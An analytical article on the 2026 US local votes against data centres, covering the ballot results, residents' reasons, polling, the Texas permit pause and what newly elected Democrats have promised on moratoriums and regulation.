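| Approved | Requirement for a public vote on certain large projects | 2 |
| Approved | Financial guarantees from developers that want tax breaks | 1 |
| Approved | Non-binding statement of opposition | 2 |
| Rejected | Non-binding statement of support | 7 |
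| Rejected | Rezoning of land so that companies could build data centres | 4 |
| Rejected | Permission for data centres in a particular area | 1 |
| Rejected | Terms for a village's negotiations with a data centre company | 1 |
| Rejected | Extra review of large developments, including data centres | 1 |

The exception is the last row, where voters in Harwood, North Dakota, rejected an additional check on industrial projects. Nine of the other 40 results have no legal force. The three moratoriums, all in Maine, last only six months, but some of the bans will probably last much longer. Several Ohio communities and Edgewater, Florida, wrote theirs into their charters, the local equivalent of a constitution.

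Voters in Piqua, Ohio, a city of 20,000 people, removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported Meta's planned $1 billion data centre there (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*).

Residents gave mostly practical reasons. They worried about water, electricity demand, land and noise from cooling systems and generators, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) adds electricity costs, local control and the speed of construction. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) emphasises pollution and utility bills, which Black environmental organisations had been campaigning about for years. Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor interviewed in *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest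 Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026), said some people also resented the power of technology billionaires.

Hardly any of these reasons concern what AI models can do. A resident might oppose a data centre because of its noise and have no view on safety tests, while someone who fears advanced AI might not mind where companies build data centres. The votes are therefore good evidence of what voters think about data centres, but only weak evidence of their views on frontier AI.

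The 40-out-of-41 result also overstates how one-sided opinion is across the country, because many of the measures came from places where opponents had already organised. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan grassroots campaign, supported charter amendments in ten cities and villages, and that all ten passed, several with over 70% of the vote. Still, broader surveys also found majority opposition. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. In NBC's national exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose one in their own community.

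### Did AI decide the election?

The exit poll also found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. This seems to contradict a survey of more than 6,000 people by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, which ranked AI only 29th in importance among 39 issues. Rogelberg reported the ranking in June, and AI had risen further than any other issue, so some of the difference could be real change. The questions also measure different things, because voters can call many issues "major" but a ranking compares issues with each other. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, so its figure must include people who were thinking about their electricity bills.

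Democrats had a strong year for many reasons, including the cost of living and Trump's unpopularity. Candidates often presented data centres as part of the same complaint about prices, but those who opposed them did not always win. In a Republican primary in Utah in June, Karianne Lisonbee attacked Representative Blake Moore over a huge proposed data centre. Moore did not oppose it, asking only that local communities have a say over water and other resources, and he won.

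Texas provides better evidence that the issue of data centres influenced politicians. Governor Greg Abbott had presided over their rapid expansion, and his Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, blamed him for its speed. On 21 September, six weeks before the election, he told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centres. Electoral competition seems to have moved Abbott towards his challenger's position. Lee, Moretti and Butler found little sign of this effect in Congress. The permits stopped before anyone voted, although Abbott still lost the election.

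### Slower construction, or construction elsewhere?

A company that cannot build in one town can usually try another, as the Genetics Institute did in the early 1980s when it left Somerville for Boston and then Cambridge. Most of the 41 votes took place in small communities, and a developer looking for cheap land and power has thousands of others to choose from. If only a few dozen towns have bans, the likely result is some delay, higher costs and data centres built in different places.

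Many voters would still count that as a success. A ban keeps noise and water use out of a town even if the company builds 50 miles away. It gives less protection against higher electricity bills, because distant places often share a grid and a new data centre anywhere on it can raise prices.

Statewide limits could affect the whole industry. Goldman Sachs estimates that states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned American capacity, according to Stanciuc, though most of it may still go ahead under new conditions. Texas matters most. Nexus Hubbard, a site under construction there, is designed for 6,400 megawatts, mainly for Anthropic, compared with up to 1,400 for Meta's project in Piqua. A company could move a project that large to another state, but it would have to find power there and begin years of work again.

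Even a shortage of data centres might not slow the most advanced AI proportionately. Companies could reserve their best computers for training new models and raise prices for customers, or build more abroad. The measures limit only where and how much companies build, and none sets a safety standard for the models run in the data centres.

### What the winners have promised

The new Democratic governors of Texas, Ohio and Georgia have all promised moratoriums on new data centres, according to Mansoor. Maine's incoming governor, Hannah Pingree, has also called for a pause. Hinojosa, the new governor of Texas, wants hers to last until the state passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. Democrats won the state's House of Representatives but not its Senate, so she will need Republican votes for those laws. The legislative session that could pass them ends in mid-2027.

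In Georgia, Democrats won control of the Public Service Commission for the first time since 1996. The little-known commission regulates electricity prices and the power company's plans for new plants. Even without a moratorium, it could therefore make data centres pay more of the cost of supplying their electricity.

Democrats in Congress have so far been clearer about the investigations they plan than about the laws they want. Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts said technology executives would need to "plant new forests" to supply the paper for all the subpoenas. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, called the revolt against data centres an early sign of a bigger political upheaval over AI. Abdul El-Sayed, Michigan's new senator, wants federal regulation of data centres as well as local moratoriums.

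A Democratic majority can hold hearings on its own from January, but most laws need 60 votes in the Senate. The Democratic caucus there had 47 members before the election, so seven gains would bring it to 54. Trump can also veto any bill until January 2029. If every House member voted, even 258 Democrats would be 32 votes short of the two-thirds needed to override him.
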